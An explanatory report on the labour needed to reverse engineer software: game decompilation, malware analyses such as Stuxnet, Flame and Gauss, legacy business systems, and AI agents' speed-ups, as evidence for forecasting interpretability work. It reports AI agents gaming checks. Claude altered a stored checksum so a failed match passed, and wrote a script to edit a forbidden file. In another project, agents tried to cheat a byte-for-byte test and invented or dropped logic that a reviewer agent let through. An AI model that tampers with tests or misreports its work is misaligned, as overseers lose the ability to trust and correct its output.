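A late December 2025 copy of *Progress Reports*, the index of Luke Street's site decomp.dev, lists 72 projects, nearly all of them games. Only three had reached 100 percent, and one of those was an emulator that Nintendo had used on the GameCube. Half were below about 19 percent, and 29 were below 10 percent. Eleven unfinished projects hadn't been updated for at least three months. Most of these had barely started, but F-Zero X had been at 95.05 percent for four months.

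This is not a completion rate of 3 in 72, because the unfinished projects may still be finished. A project at 5 percent may be six weeks old, and a volunteer who stops for three months can come back. Super Mario Strikers was at 25.55 percent in December and on Android Authority's list of finished games by September. The index is also not a representative sample. A commenter in *decomp dev*, a thread on the discussion site Tildes, noted that it relied on projects to submit their own data and lacked many Nintendo 64 games, which were the ones most often finished. Some teams stayed away because they didn't want the attention. Street founded the site only in 2024, so it is unlikely to show many projects abandoned before then, which would make the share of finished projects look too high.

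A project can also end for reasons unrelated to difficulty. The publisher Take-Two filed a copyright claim against a reconstruction of two Grand Theft Auto games, and the dispute ended in a settlement. Someone forecasting labour can conclude from such a case only that the work took at least as long as the programmers had already spent on it.

Statisticians call this kind of record censored. An unfinished project gives a lower bound on its eventual duration, and leaving it out biases the average downwards. Correcting for this bias would require each project's start date, its progress over time and some measure of activity. Decomp.dev held much of that information and by May was tracking more than 80 projects, but on 15 October 2026 Street announced that the site was closing. *decomp.dev Disables Its Public Index as AI-Assisted Ports Strain the Community* (Kicevski, 2026) reports that existing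 projects keep their individual pages, but the public index is gone and the site accepts no new projects.

Street's reasons for closing also affect the data. GamesRadar+ reported in *The community aspect of decompilation has been broken* that some people had been copying half-finished projects and completing them with AI, in some cases against the wishes of the original teams. Such a copy may look like a project that finished in weeks, although volunteers had spent years on it, and the original may look abandoned. Projects that finished before 2025 are safer evidence of how much human labour decompilation takes without much help from AI, but there are fewer of them and they tend to be easier games.

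## Malware analysis and legacy system recovery: understanding for a purpose

Fans who decompile a game usually try to cover all of it, but professional reverse engineers seldom analyze a whole program because they are paid to answer specific questions, such as what a virus steals or how an old payroll program calculates overtime.

### Guess, locate, stop

Neel Nanda's *Analogies between Software Reverse Engineering and Mechanistic Interpretability* is a set of notes from a December 2022 call with Itay Yona, an expert in software and hardware reverse engineering. Yona said that reverse engineers rarely aim to turn a whole program back into source code, which Nanda, an interpretability researcher, had pictured as the goal. Yona called fully reverse engineering a program "a massive waste of time". Binaries range from a few megabytes to hundreds, so an expert tries to understand as much as possible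 while translating as few instructions as possible.

The expert starts by running the program on many inputs to see roughly what it does, then guesses how a programmer would have built it and checks the binary for the few facts that would distinguish between those guesses. Yona's example is a program that opens compressed images. Decompressing an image takes a lot of floating-point multiplication (on numbers that can have a fractional part), and most other code does little of it. If the code that reads image files calls a certain function, that is weak evidence that the function does the decompressing, and the evidence becomes strong if the function is also full of floating-point multiplication.

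An example with invented numbers shows how two weak clues can combine into strong evidence. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, of which 20 decompress images. The image-reading code calls 400 functions, including those 20, so a function it calls has a 5 percent chance of being part of the decompressor. All 20 do heavy floating-point work, as do 80 other functions, so a function that does such work has a 20 percent chance. If the two clues are unrelated among the other functions, only about three of those will show both by chance. A function that shows both therefore has about an 87 percent chance (20 in 23) of being part of the decompressor. The expert has cut 10,000 candidates to about 23 without reading any of them closely. The guess can still fail, for example if the programmer wrote the decompressor with whole-number arithmetic.

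Experts also watch the program while it runs. To find the code that checks a serial number, they can enter a wrong number and have a debugger pause the program when it is about to open a message box. They can then trace the call stack, which lists the functions that have started but not yet finished, back to the check.

Yona decides in advance how long an approach should take, and moves to the next most promising one when that time is up. People who work like this would spend fewer hours on the same program if the question mattered less to them, so the hours they record partly reflect how much they wanted the answer.

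Nanda thought much of this would carry over to neural networks, since he also wants to find the parts of a network that matter for a task. He suggested training a small model to imitate one behaviour of a large one, working out how the small model does it, and scanning the large model for the same pattern. He considered a match to be evidence, though not rigorous evidence. He also noted a large difference between the fields, which is that programs store images and text in standard formats that an expert already knows, whereas finding out how a network represents its inputs takes a lot of work. An interpretability researcher therefore has to do that work before using the shortcuts.

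### Stuxnet and the limits of reading code

Stuxnet is a computer worm that sabotaged centrifuges in Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. A Belarusian security company announced it in the summer of 2010, and the American company Symantec started its own analysis on 13 July. When Symantec announced its *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2010), it described many weeks of work by "many individuals" but gave no headcount. According to iTnews' *Stuxnet dissected*, Symantec's Kevin Hogan kept some of his best people on the worm into early 2011. The independent software analyst Geoff Chappell wrote that the security companies had each apparently put man-months into it.

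Based on these descriptions, a very rough estimate is that Symantec put 1.8 to 5.8 person-years into analysing Stuxnet, assuming three to ten people worked on it full time for seven months. Symantec estimated that a core team of five to ten people wrote Stuxnet in six months, which is 2.5 to 5 person-years, excluding testing and management. Analysing the worm may therefore have taken about as much labour as writing its core, although the first figure rests on an assumed headcount and the second is an outsider's estimate.

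From this work, Symantec learned how Stuxnet spread, how it contacted its operators and how it infected industrial controllers, the small computers that run machinery. The company believed it had uncovered "all the major and even minor details", but it didn't know what the worm was meant to attack. It had extracted all the code that Stuxnet sends to the controllers. That code sets numbered addresses to certain values, but it doesn't show whether an address belongs to a pump, a centrifuge or a conveyor belt. Symantec asked people who had programmed such controllers in several industries to get in touch.

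Ralph Langner, a specialist in industrial control systems, worked on Stuxnet with his team for three years and identified the Iranian nuclear programme as the target. They couldn't have explained the attacks from the binary alone. Their full report, *To Kill a Centrifuge*, which Langner (2013) announced that November, combines the code with intelligence about the plant's design, footage from the plant floor and background on how enrichment works.

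Stuxnet contained two attacks. The one that got most of the attention changed the speed of the centrifuges' rotors. The other, older attack was designed to damage the rotors by raising the pressure, and Schneier on Security's *More on Stuxnet* (2013) describes it as about ten times as complex. Langner thinks nobody would have discovered it if the attackers hadn't later released the simpler one. Symantec had declared its analysis nearly complete three years before Langner published his explanation of the more complex attack, so an expert team's belief that it has found everything is weak evidence that it has.

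Neural network researchers could face the same difficulty. They might establish exactly when a component of a model raises a certain number and which later components use it, and still not know what the number represents. Labour estimates would have to include the time needed to find that out from evidence outside the parameters.

SentinelOne's *fast16* (2026) describes sabotage software whose core components date from 2005. The software alters high-precision calculation programs in memory so that they give slightly wrong results. It was undocumented until that analysis was published, about two decades after its creation, so the gap doesn't measure how hard it was to understand. The early accounts also left questions open. Reversemode's *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine* (2026) examines only the function that targets physics simulations. According to Security Boulevard's *Pre-Stuxnet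 Sabotage Malware 'Fast16' Linked to US-Iran Cyber Tensions* (2026), the analysts had three candidates for the software under attack: two engineering packages and a program that models the movement of water.

### Flame and the ten-year forecast

Flame is a rare case in which experts made forecasts about a reverse engineering job before doing it. It is a spying toolkit that recorded audio, took screenshots and copied documents from computers in the Middle East. Researchers announced it on 28 May 2012. In its question-and-answer page *The Flame*, the Russian security company Kaspersky counted about 20 modules and said it was still investigating what most of them were for.

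Several people predicted how long a full analysis would take. eSecurity Planet's *Understanding the Flame Malware* quotes Symantec analyst Thakur, and Virus Bulletin's *Flame worm one of the most complex threats ever discovered* (2012) reports what researchers in general expected. TheBlaze's *One of the most complex threats ever discovered* (2012) repeats a prediction that Alexander Gostev, Kaspersky's chief security expert, gave to Wired.

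| Forecaster | Time needed for Flame |
|---|---|
| Thakur, Symantec | Weeks, if not months |
| Researchers cited by Virus Bulletin | Several months at least |
| Kaspersky's question-and-answer page | Probably a year |
| Gostev, Kaspersky | Possibly ten years |

If "weeks" means four weeks, the longest forecast is 130 times the shortest. All four forecasts came from professionals who could examine the code, and the two longest came from the same company.

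The analysts based their estimate on one earlier case, Stuxnet. Kaspersky noted that Stuxnet's 500 kilobytes had taken several months to analyse, and that Flame was 20 megabytes. By those figures Flame is 40 times as large, so if "several" means six and labour grows in proportion to size, it should take 20 years. Elsewhere on the page, Kaspersky called Flame about 20 times as large, which gives ten years, the same as Gostev's figure.

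The one-year forecast makes sense only if analysts could skip most of the file. According to Kaspersky, Flame is big largely because it includes many libraries, among them public ones for compression and databases, and an interpreter for the scripting language Lua. As with the libraries in the Touhou games, nobody needed to reverse engineer the public ones again. Kaspersky estimated that the attackers had written a little over 3,000 lines of Lua, which an average developer could write and debug in about a month. Analysts also had to read compiled attack code, but Scientific American's *"Flame" Malware Greatly Expands the Scope of Cyber Warfare* reports that Flame's programmers had apparently done nothing to disguise it. File size was therefore a poor measure of the work, even when comparing two pieces of malware.

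Analysts kept finding new things about Flame for some time. Kaspersky first said that Flame had no major similarities with Stuxnet, but weeks later it found a Flame module that a 2009 version of Stuxnet had also used. Its *Lessons learned from Flame, three years later* (2015) admits, "We were wrong." CERT Polska's *More human than human* (August 2012) observes that one of the earliest reports on Flame had mostly described the malware's behaviour from outside, and examines how Flame injects code into other programs. Kaspersky's *New investigation points to three new Flame-related malicious programs* is based on an investigation of the servers that controlled Flame.

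Meanwhile, the practical need for a full analysis had shrunk. Iran's computer emergency team had tools to detect and remove Flame on the day of the announcement, and the attackers soon sent the remaining copies a command to delete themselves. Kaspersky's retrospective lists ten lessons from the case and doesn't mention a completed analysis.

In *Flame 2.0*, Guerrero-Saade and Cutler (2019) identified samples of a newer version of Flame, which the attackers had built in early 2014. The researchers called this version "largely a mystery". They couldn't read its modules, which are encrypted with a key that the operators supply when they start the malware.

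It is hard to say which of the 2012 forecasts was right, because none of the forecasters said what would count as fully understanding Flame. Apparently nobody has announced reaching that point, though even the ten-year forecast ran out in 2022. A forecast about frontier models could end the same way, with the people doing the work moving on once they have the answers they need.

### Packing, encryption and Gauss

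Most malware authors try harder than Flame's to slow analysts down. A common method is packing, in which the author compresses or encrypts the program and adds a small routine that restores it in memory when it runs. The processor can't run packed instructions, so an analyst can start the program on an isolated test machine (a sandbox) and copy the restored version from memory.

This is harder if the malware decrypts only the piece it is about to use. Check Point Research's *Generative AI for Reverse Engineering* describes such malware. A copy of its memory mixes encrypted and readable pieces and lacks whatever wasn't loaded at that moment. Check Point considers decrypting the program function by function, without running it, the most reliable approach. The analyst then has to reconstruct the decryption routine before starting on the question that prompted the analysis.

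Yona was confident that patience gets an analyst through such defences. The computer can run the program, he argued, so the program must decrypt itself at some point. Gauss, a relative of Flame that Kaspersky found in 2012, is an exception, because one of its modules decrypts itself only on the computer it was made for. Kaspersky's *The Mystery of the Encrypted Gauss Payload* explains how the module recognises that computer:

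1. It lists the folders in which Windows looks for programs, and the items in the Program Files folder whose names begin with an unusual character, such as an Arabic or Hebrew letter.
2. It joins the entries in pairs, adds a fixed string of bytes to each pair, and puts the result through a hash function, which turns any text into a short code that is hard to reverse. It then hashes that code another 10,000 times.
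3. It compares the final code with one stored in the file. If they match, it makes the decryption key from the same pair of names and runs the hidden part.

An analyst can read all of this and still not learn the names, because the file contains only the final code. Kaspersky tried millions of combinations without success and asked the public for help. It noted that the hidden section was big enough to hold a Stuxnet-like attack on industrial equipment.

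How long guessing takes depends on how many names there are to try. A reader of Cryptography Engineering's *On Gauss* (2012) measured about five milliseconds per guess on an ordinary computer. At that rate, a million guesses would take less than an hour and a half. But a million plausible names for each half of the pair would make a trillion pairs, which would take the same computer almost 160 years. Hardware a thousand times as fast would finish in about two months. At any speed, the search fails if the right names aren't on the lists. According to the post, any break would probably come from such a search or from luck.

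*The Cousins of Stuxnet* (Bencsáth, Pék, Buttyán and colleagues, 2012) reported that nobody in the research community had yet managed to analyse the module. In April 2020, abc882 asked on a password-cracking forum, *What ever happened with Gauss?* (2020), and there seems to have been no public report of a solution since. Even the key might not answer every question. Kaspersky's Roel Schouwenberg warned in Dark Reading's *Crypto Experts Called On To Crack Cyberspy Tool's Encryption* that analysts might never learn exactly which system the attackers were after.

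A developer who wants to understand its own model has all the parameters and can run the model on any input, so a forecast should leave out the work malware analysts do to undo packing and encryption. But a model might resemble Gauss, whose hidden part runs only on the right computer, in having a behaviour that appears only for inputs no researcher has thought to try. The researcher would still have the parameters behind that behaviour, whereas Gauss's analysts could not read the hidden part.

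### Recovering the rules of an old business system

Many large companies depend on systems whose programmers have left and whose documents are missing or out of date. A replacement must follow the same business rules, so somebody has to find out what they are. An invented example shows how. A shop's staff enter returned goods on a screen. Most returns go through at once, but some appear as "awaiting approval", and nobody remembers why. A log of changes to the database shows that the delayed returns get status 7. A search for that status turns up these lines in a stored procedure, a small program kept inside the database:

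```sql
IF @days_since_sale > 30 AND @customer_type <> 'T'
  SET @status = 7
```

So a return needs approval if the sale was more than 30 days ago, unless the customer is type T. Someone in accounts explains that T means trade customers. The team now has the rule, although it may never find out why the limit is 30 days. It also needs to check the compiled program that runs when staff press the button, in case that program makes another exception before it calls the procedure.

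In *From Black Box to Blueprint*, Palanisamy and Thiagarajan (2025) describe a real job of this sort done by their employer, the consultancy Thoughtworks. The client's system had more than 650 database tables, 1,200 stored procedures and nearly 350 screens, and served 24 areas of the business. Its core was 45 compiled libraries without source code, each with thousands of functions. The client had already tried and failed several times to modernise it.

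The team set out to specify what the system does, without recovering its code. It began with the screens, the database and a partial log of changes, and had a language model suggest which procedures and tables each function probably used. Then it turned to the compiled libraries, where its first three approaches failed. When the team gave the model all the functions in a library, the model ran out of room, though it could take in a million tokens (pieces of words). When given batches of a few hundred functions, it gave descriptions of them that were in large part made up. Translating one function at a time produced translations that the team could not check or connect, and some of the functions turned out to be standard library code.

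The method that worked was close to Yona's. The team searched the text stored in one library for the name of a database table, found the function that used it, and followed the calls upwards from there. This cut the number of functions the team had to study for one task from more than 4,000 to just over 40. At one point the team told the model what the team was looking for, and the model began reporting it everywhere, so the team had to start again with a fresh context. Users and administrators of the old system then checked the finished specification.

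Thoughtworks completed only this slice. It estimated that the full job would take six months with a team of up to 20 people. That is at most 10 person-years, or about 750 hours for each area of the business. Thoughtworks hoped to sell this work, and nobody can compare its estimate with the outcome because the client hired another firm. The estimate is more likely to be too low than too high, since planners tend to underestimate large jobs.

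Even so, it shows how much the team expected to skip. If each of the 45 libraries had only 2,000 functions, there would be 90,000 in all. Ten person-years of 1,800 hours each would allow 12 minutes per function, with no time left for screens or stored procedures. The plan was realistic only if the team could skip most functions or use the model to handle them.

Legacy teams, unlike malware analysts, can check their work by giving the old and new systems the same inputs and comparing the outputs. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026) mentions overnight processing at banks as work that suits AI agents for this reason. But the comparison covers only the cases that come up. If the shop's trade customers return nothing during the trial, a new system that leaves out type T will pass.

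### From a part to the whole

Scaling up from these efforts could overestimate or underestimate the work needed to understand a whole system. If a team can answer one question by studying 40 of a library's 4,000 functions, simple scaling implies that understanding the whole library would take 100 times as much work. That could be too high, because many of the other functions are standard code that the compiler added, and a team works faster once it knows a system. It could also be too low, because the Thoughtworks team studied functions that it could reach from a table name, and other functions may have no such starting point. Answering a hundred separate questions would also not show how the parts affect one another.

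Scaling up from answers to particular questions has a more basic problem. Yona's shortcuts start from a behaviour the expert already knows about. For example, someone looking for a serial number check can make the error message appear. Olah's question is about what a model will never do, so there is no known behaviour to start from. Interpretability teams can save labour by stopping early, as malware analysts do, only if they choose narrower questions than Olah's.

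The labour in these records, excluding time spent defeating encryption, is therefore roughly a lower bound on what it would take to fully understand any one program. Full understanding may take far more. Symantec's analysts had all of Stuxnet's controller code within months, but Langner's team took three years, helped by information about the plant, to explain what both attacks did.

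## How far tools and AI agents have cut the labour

The people in all these records used software that did part of the work. A reverse engineer with nearly seven years in IT security made this point in reply to Nanda's notes, and thought Yona had overlooked it. The engineer argued that manual reverse engineering is feasible only because toolmakers have spent a few decades automating everything they know how to automate. The engineer worked on such tools and admitted to a bias in their favour. But customers seem to have valued them too, since the makers of IDA, one of the main tools, could apparently charge whatever they wanted until rivals such as Ghidra appeared.

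The hours recorded for software projects therefore leave out a lot of earlier work by toolmakers. Interpretability is a much younger field, and its researchers may have to build equivalent tools before they can work at a similar pace.

### From bytes to something like C

IDA, Ghidra and a third tool, Binary Ninja, go through roughly the same steps when someone opens a binary. This automatic analysis can take hours for a large program. The function `damage_actor`, which subtracts from a character's health, is small enough to follow all the way through. Compiled for a PC, it could be these 20 bytes:

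```
8B 47 1C 29 F0 89 47 1C 85 C0 7F 07 C7 47 20 03 00 00 00 C3
```

Disassembly comes first:

```
      mov   eax, [rdi+28]
      sub   eax, esi
      mov   [rdi+28], eax
      test  eax, eax
      jg    end
      mov   dword ptr [rdi+32], 3
end:  ret
```

Instructions vary in length, so the tool has to work out where each one begins. If it started one byte late here, it would read the next three bytes as a subtraction involving the number 41 that the program never performs.

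The tool then draws a control-flow graph, a map of the routes the processor can take through the function. The instruction `jg` jumps to the end if the new health is above zero. Otherwise the processor runs the next line, which stores a 3, and then reaches the end. A route that splits and rejoins like this, with an extra step on one side, is an `if` statement.

Data-flow analysis follows each value from where the program sets it to where the program uses it. This function uses `rdi` and `esi` without setting them first, so both must come from the caller. It subtracts `esi` from the number stored 28 bytes after the address in `rdi`, then tests the result. The register `eax` held that result only temporarily, so the tool can leave it out from here on.

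Next, the tool infers types. The function uses `rdi` as an address and reads numbers stored 28 and 32 bytes after it, so `rdi` probably points to a structure with at least two fields. Compilers use `jg` for numbers that may be negative, which suggests that the first field is a signed number. The tool can also carry types from one function to another, for example when the program passes a value to a library routine whose input types are known.

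Finally, the tool writes something close to C:

```c
void sub_401A20(struct_1 *a1, int a2) {
  a1->field_1C -= a2;
  if (a1->field_1C <= 0)
    a1->field_20 = 3;
}
```

Apart from the placeholder names, this is the unreadable first version that a matching project might start from. It took no human labour to produce, but a person still has to find out that `field_1C` is health.

Some tools go further and replace a familiar pattern with a single name. For example, a complicated-looking series of instructions may turn out to be an optimized way to copy a string. The reverse engineer who replied to Nanda thought this kind of pattern-finding might transfer to neural networks, but that the steps before the graph would be much less useful there. Compilers also tend to keep one copy of a routine and call it from many places, so an analyst only has to work it out once, but the reverse engineer doubted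 that networks would do the same.

Conventional tools produce exact matches much less often. In *Decompiling a Nintendo 64 Game in 84 Days*, Lewis (2026) reports that m2c, which drafts C from assembly, matched 17 of the 1,830 unmatched functions it was run on.

### Two snowboarding games

Lewis has decompiled two related Nintendo 64 games, which allows a rough before-and-after comparison. Snowboard Kids 2 took 596 days, while the original Snowboard Kids, which Lewis finished in August 2026 with much better AI, took 84 days.

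The first project's repository dates from 28 September 2024, according to ecosyste.ms' *snowboardkids2-decomp*. At first, Lewis chose functions and tried them alone before using agents as research assistants. Later, a script ran the agent, Anthropic's Claude, in a loop. The script picked the function that looked easiest, and Claude wrote C, compiled it and compared the result with the original. If the two matched, Claude saved the code; otherwise, it listed the function as too difficult. The loop could run unattended for more than eight hours. In *The Unexpected Effectiveness of One-Shot Decompilation with Claude*, Lewis reports making more progress in three weeks this way than in the previous three months.

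That is at least a fourfold increase in speed. In some ways it is better evidence than the comparison between the two games, because the programmer, the game and the compiler stayed the same. But the loop worked on the easiest functions first, so the increase was bound to shrink.

*The Long Tail of LLM-Assisted Decompilation* (Lewis, 2026) reports that the matched share of a game's code rose quickly from about 25 percent to 58 percent, and then progress slowed. Lewis sped it up again by giving Claude functions that resembled ones it had already matched, and reached about 75 percent before progress stalled in early January 2026 with 157 functions left. Those were only about 5 percent of the game's 2,995 functions, so if the 75 percent measures code by size, they were on average about six times as long as the finished ones.

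Claude mostly gave up on functions of over 1,000 instructions. It also had trouble with mathematical routines and with graphics code, where the original programmers had used shorthand commands that the compiler expanded and rearranged. Lewis knew that one mathematical routine, only 86 instructions long, computed an inverse square root, but for months neither Lewis nor Claude could find C that compiled to the right instructions.

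In that case the understanding was complete and only the match was missing. Lewis found the same in the second project, where the difficulty was generally in expressing a function's logic in C rather than in working out what it did. Someone who only wanted to understand the program could have stopped earlier, so the long time that matching projects spend on their last functions may exaggerate how hard those functions are to understand.

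Every function in Snowboard Kids 2 eventually matched, although Lewis mentions in *Snowboard Kids 2 is 100% Decompiled* that some of the C still contains assembly. If the 596 days began when the repository was created, the project ended in mid-May 2026, and the last 5 percent of functions took over a fifth of the time.

Lewis also cites Pilotwings 64, a flight simulator, as evidence that a motivated and expert human team can go just as fast:

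| | Snowboard Kids 2 | Snowboard Kids | Pilotwings 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions | 2,995 | 2,145 | About 1,800 |
| Days | 596 | 84 | 74 |
| Functions per day | 5 | 26 | 24 |
| AI agents | Increasingly, from partway through | Throughout | None mentioned |

The second snowboarding game Lewis worked on, Snowboard Kids, went five times as fast per function as the first. He had almost two years of experience by then, which probably explains part of the difference. But the game's compiler made the work harder. Its makers used IDO, a proprietary compiler whose output is so sensitive to small changes in the source that fans have had to reverse engineer parts of the compiler. Both Lewis and the agents were poor at reproducing its output.

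Experts from the decompilation community also intervened in about 4.8 percent of the commits (saved changes) that matched functions. If each commit matched one function, they worked on around 100 functions, presumably among the hardest. Lewis says no amount of AI could have replaced these experts.

Pilotwings 64 is not a clean comparison either, because it has fewer functions but more compiled code. Still, it shows that the speed achieved in the 84 days is possible without AI. Nobody has published the hours worked on any of the three games. At most, the table suggests that agents may have let one experienced person, with some expert help, keep up with a good team. If that team had five people working as hard as Lewis, the agents cut the labour by a factor of about five without saving any calendar time. Melee's team sped up even more over roughly the months in which Lewis finished both games,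 though perhaps not only because of AI.

Agents also build on work that people have already done. In the second project they began with more than a hundred pieces of Nintendo's standard library, whose source is available online, and Lewis had to prompt them firmly to use that source instead of decompiling the same functions from scratch. They also kept a shared file of the compiler's quirks, so that what they learned from one function could help with the next. According to TechSpot, volunteers had already spent five or six years on many of the games finished in the rush of autumn 2026, and AI completed the last stretch of work.

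### Functions that agents keep failing

Many things affect a project's speed, so it is also useful to test tools on a fixed set of functions. gambiconf's *Can LLMs Really Do Matching Decompilation* describes a test on 60 functions, with ten easy, ten medium and ten hard ones from each of two games, Sonic Advance 3 and the Nintendo 64 game Animal Forest. The author first ran conventional tools on every function, then gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 up to 12 attempts at those that remained. The author ran the whole test three times.

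On average, 74 percent of the functions matched. The conventional tools alone matched none of the 30 from Sonic Advance 3 and four or five of the 30 from Animal Forest. Of the 60 functions, 41 matched in every run, 12 matched in none, and seven matched in some. Nearly half of the model's matches came on its first attempt. If a function hadn't matched by the third attempt, its chance of ever matching fell to about a quarter. An agent that fails on a function will therefore usually fail on it again, so rerunning it is an expensive way to match more functions.

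Whole games are harder than the test suggests. The same author then used Claude Code on Klonoa, a 2001 Game Boy Advance game that nobody had started to decompile. Klonoa's functions are unusually large, and gambiconf's *Starting a Decompilation Project from Zero* reports a match for 51 percent of the game.

Newer models have moved the limit a long way. Popular AI (2026), in *Frontier AI can now reverse-engineer software binaries*, gives OpenAI's results on SRE-Bench, a set of reverse engineering tasks built from private programs that the models are unlikely to have seen in training:

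| Model | Solved on one attempt | Solved within four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.9% | 68.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.0% | 99.2% |

Sol, like Sonnet, kept failing on the same tasks. If its chance of success had been the same on every task and every attempt, four attempts would have solved about 96 percent of the tasks, but the real figure is much lower. Astra solved nearly all the tasks it had failed at first within three more attempts. These results needed a lot of computing power, and tasks prepared for a test are tidier than most real jobs, but the gain from one model to the next is large, so any estimate of how much labour AI saves will quickly go out of date.

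It also matters what a benchmark counts as success. Decompile-Bench has 72,059 items, and AIMS's *Decompile-Bench* explains that its metric compares the text of a decompiler's output with the text of the original source. It doesn't check whether the code runs correctly. The reverse engineer behind the blog Hooked on Mnemonics Worked for Me found that models often do the part of a task that looks hard, such as locating the right functions and understanding how the program decrypts its data, but then get the arithmetic slightly wrong.

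One of these slips is when a model writes C that does an addition in 64 bits although the original program did it in 32. A 32-bit register can't hold a number above about 4.29 billion, so adding 4 billion and 1 billion in one gives 705,032,704, while the model's C gives 5 billion. The two versions look almost the same, so a metric based on text would score them as nearly identical.

### A shooter that was 80 percent done after a month

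Errors like these can accumulate for weeks before anyone notices. In *500+ Billion Tokens Later* (Heumann, 2026), Maurice Heumann describes spending three months decompiling a popular first-person shooter with AI agents and several other people. He doesn't name the game, but Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens to rebuild* identifies it as Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2 (2009).

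The team wanted readable C++ that behaved like the original. In the first month, three worker agents decompiled functions while a fourth reviewed their changes. The agents read the binary through IDA, tracked their progress with one task per source file, and messaged one another and the humans in a chat channel. They tended to lose focus, so every hour a script prompted them to reread a document setting out the goal and the rules.

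After that month, the agents had decompiled about 80 percent of the game. The decompiled version started, showed its main menu and loaded maps, and the code was very readable. The team judged the work good.

Much of the agents' code was wrong. They had given functions the wrong inputs and structures the wrong layouts. They had also invented some logic and removed other logic that they considered unnecessary. For example, the original game read its settings directly from memory, but the agents had replaced this with a lookup table that was orders of magnitude slower.

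The reviewer had the original binary to compare against, but it let these changes through. Heumann mainly attributes this to the team never having defined correctness. The team also wanted to modernise the game and run it on other systems, so a departure from the original could be an improvement. When a worker agent justified a departure in a comment, the reviewer tended to accept the comment instead of checking the binary, so it was not an independent check on the workers.

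The team then put modernisation aside and introduced an automatic test that marked each function PASS or FAIL. According to Tom's Hardware, which summarises the rest of Heumann's account, the test compared functions byte for byte, and the agents at first tried to cheat it. By the end, 99 percent of the functions were present, 83 percent matched exactly, and the game was fully playable. TechSpot puts the number of agents at 17, more than the team had used in the first month.

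The 80 percent in the first month was the share of the game for which some code existed, and nobody knew how much of that code was right. The 83 percent is the share known to be exact. Some of the remaining functions may behave correctly without matching, so the share that works could be higher. Extrapolating from the first month would have put the end of the project about a week later, but it went on for another two months.

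Heumann's title gives the token use as more than 500 billion, and Tom's Hardware reports a later estimate of 600 to 700 billion. Heumann put the cost at about €1,200 with subscriptions, or $200,000 to $250,000 without them. The higher figure would pay an experienced programmer for a year or more. The number of hours people spent is unknown. Agents clearly reduced the human labour, but they replaced part of it with computing that is expensive without a subscription.

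### What an exact test saves

An oracle, an automatic test of whether a piece of work is correct, saves the time people would otherwise spend checking. Suppose a programmer needs 60 minutes to write a function and 15 to check it. If agents do all the writing and the programmer still does the checking, the labour falls by a factor of five, from 75 minutes to 15, and faster agents can't reduce it further. With an oracle, the programmer is needed only for functions that keep failing. Without one, the real saving might be smaller than in this invented example, because readable code with confident comments may take longer to check than rough code with obvious gaps.

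The agents must also be unable to change the test. While working on Snowboard Kids 2, Claude once failed to match a function and changed the stored checksum that the build is compared with, so the wrong result passed. Lewis had to undo all the later work. Lewis then blocked changes to the checksum and several other shortcuts, but still saw Claude write a script to edit a file it had been told to leave alone. In the 60-function test, the author let Claude submit C code and change nothing else.

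A partial match score is less reliable than a test of whether the match is perfect. Lewis's tools showed what percentage of a function matched, and the permuter's random changes sometimes raised that score by deleting a function call that the original game needed. Claude then built on the altered code and got further from a real match, and Lewis eventually removed the permuter from the Snowboard Kids 2 project. The permuter was more useful with the IDO compiler. In the 60-function test, it helped to match seven of Claude's near misses in Animal Forest across the three runs, but there the program used the permuter's version only if it matched perfectly.

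Heumann's project is the best single piece of evidence that oracles matter, because the game and the goal were largely the same before and after the team added the test. But it wasn't a controlled experiment, since the team also added agents and dropped some of its aims. Nobody can say exactly how bad the first month's code was, because the team didn't have the test then.

### Agents without an exact test

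Richard Astbury's version of Xenon 2, a 1989 spaceship game, may be an example of success without an oracle. *From 8086 to AI* (Astbury, 2026) describes using GitHub Copilot to rebuild the game in JavaScript without the source code, starting from a DOS program of 123,496 bytes and the original graphics and level files. JavaScript doesn't compile to DOS machine instructions, so Astbury couldn't test the rebuild by comparing its bytes with the original's. Anyone can play the result in a browser, and an AI player that Astbury built beat one of the bosses.

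The Xenon 2 rewrite succeeded in reproducing the game's behaviour, with little sign of the large team or budget that Heumann needed. It is weaker evidence of understanding. Heumann's shooter also started and loaded maps when much of its logic was wrong, and nothing comparable to a byte-for-byte test has shown how closely the Xenon 2 rewrite follows the original. Xenon 2 is also a small program. In the statement Koebler quotes, Street complained that people were using AI to rush out "half-baked, barely-functional" ports of games that others were still decompiling. Street agreed, however, that AI can speed up decompilation significantly, given guidance, human input and code review.

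Even in a matching project, no automatic test can show whether names and documentation are correct. Lewis found Claude reasonably good at tidying its own code and, while documenting how the game handles cheat codes, came across one that nobody had known about. The Klonoa project turned up a hidden joke that had gone unnoticed for 25 years. Such discoveries suggest that the work produces some understanding, and players can check them in the game.

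Lewis writes that if the aim is to understand a game, code that matches but is ugly is hardly better than the original assembly. This limits how much a forecaster can infer from the speed of matching. If quality control and documentation make up half of the labour (in ReC98 they took more), using agents to eliminate all the other work would only halve the total. The total would fall further if agents could also document the code well, but someone would have to check that they had.

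The gains look smaller when people use language models to understand code with no automatic test. Researchers watched 24 novices and 24 experts reverse engineer software for over 109 hours. With a model's help, the novices' comprehension rate almost doubled and matched that of the experts, but the experts gained little. The models made the first look at functions containing well-known algorithms up to 2.4 times faster, but they also misled people with invented details. These models assisted people rather than working alone as agents, and current models are probably better. Even so, the experts' gain was far smaller than the fivefold difference between Lewis's two games.

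Searching for something that may not be there is harder still, and it is closer to what Olah wants from interpretability. In one benchmark, agents had to say whether someone had added a backdoor (a secret way to get in) to a program called Dropbear. A reverse engineer who reviewed the results found that Claude had picked out the right function in two runs out of three. But it had also reported a backdoor in both runs on a clean copy, and no agent found the backdoor when it was in a different function. Five runs of one model are very few, but in those runs Claude's report of a backdoor was no evidence that the program contained one.

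## Turning project records into an estimate for a frontier model

With good agents, an exact test and some expert help, one person decompiled a small game in under three months. A simple formula turns a record like that into an estimate for something much larger:

```
labour        = number of units × labour per unit
calendar time = labour / (workers × speed-up)
```

A unit is a piece of the artifact that people explain one at a time, such as a function in a program. Labour per unit is the average human time spent on each unit, including failed attempts. Workers are the people working at once. The speed-up is how many times faster they get through units than the people in the record did. If the people in the record used agents, the labour per unit already reflects that help, so a forecaster shouldn't count it again in the speed-up.

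### One feature for one function

The calculations below use Lewis's rates of about 5 functions a day for Snowboard Kids 2 and 25.5 for Snowboard Kids. They count him as one full-time worker and exclude the work of the experts who helped.

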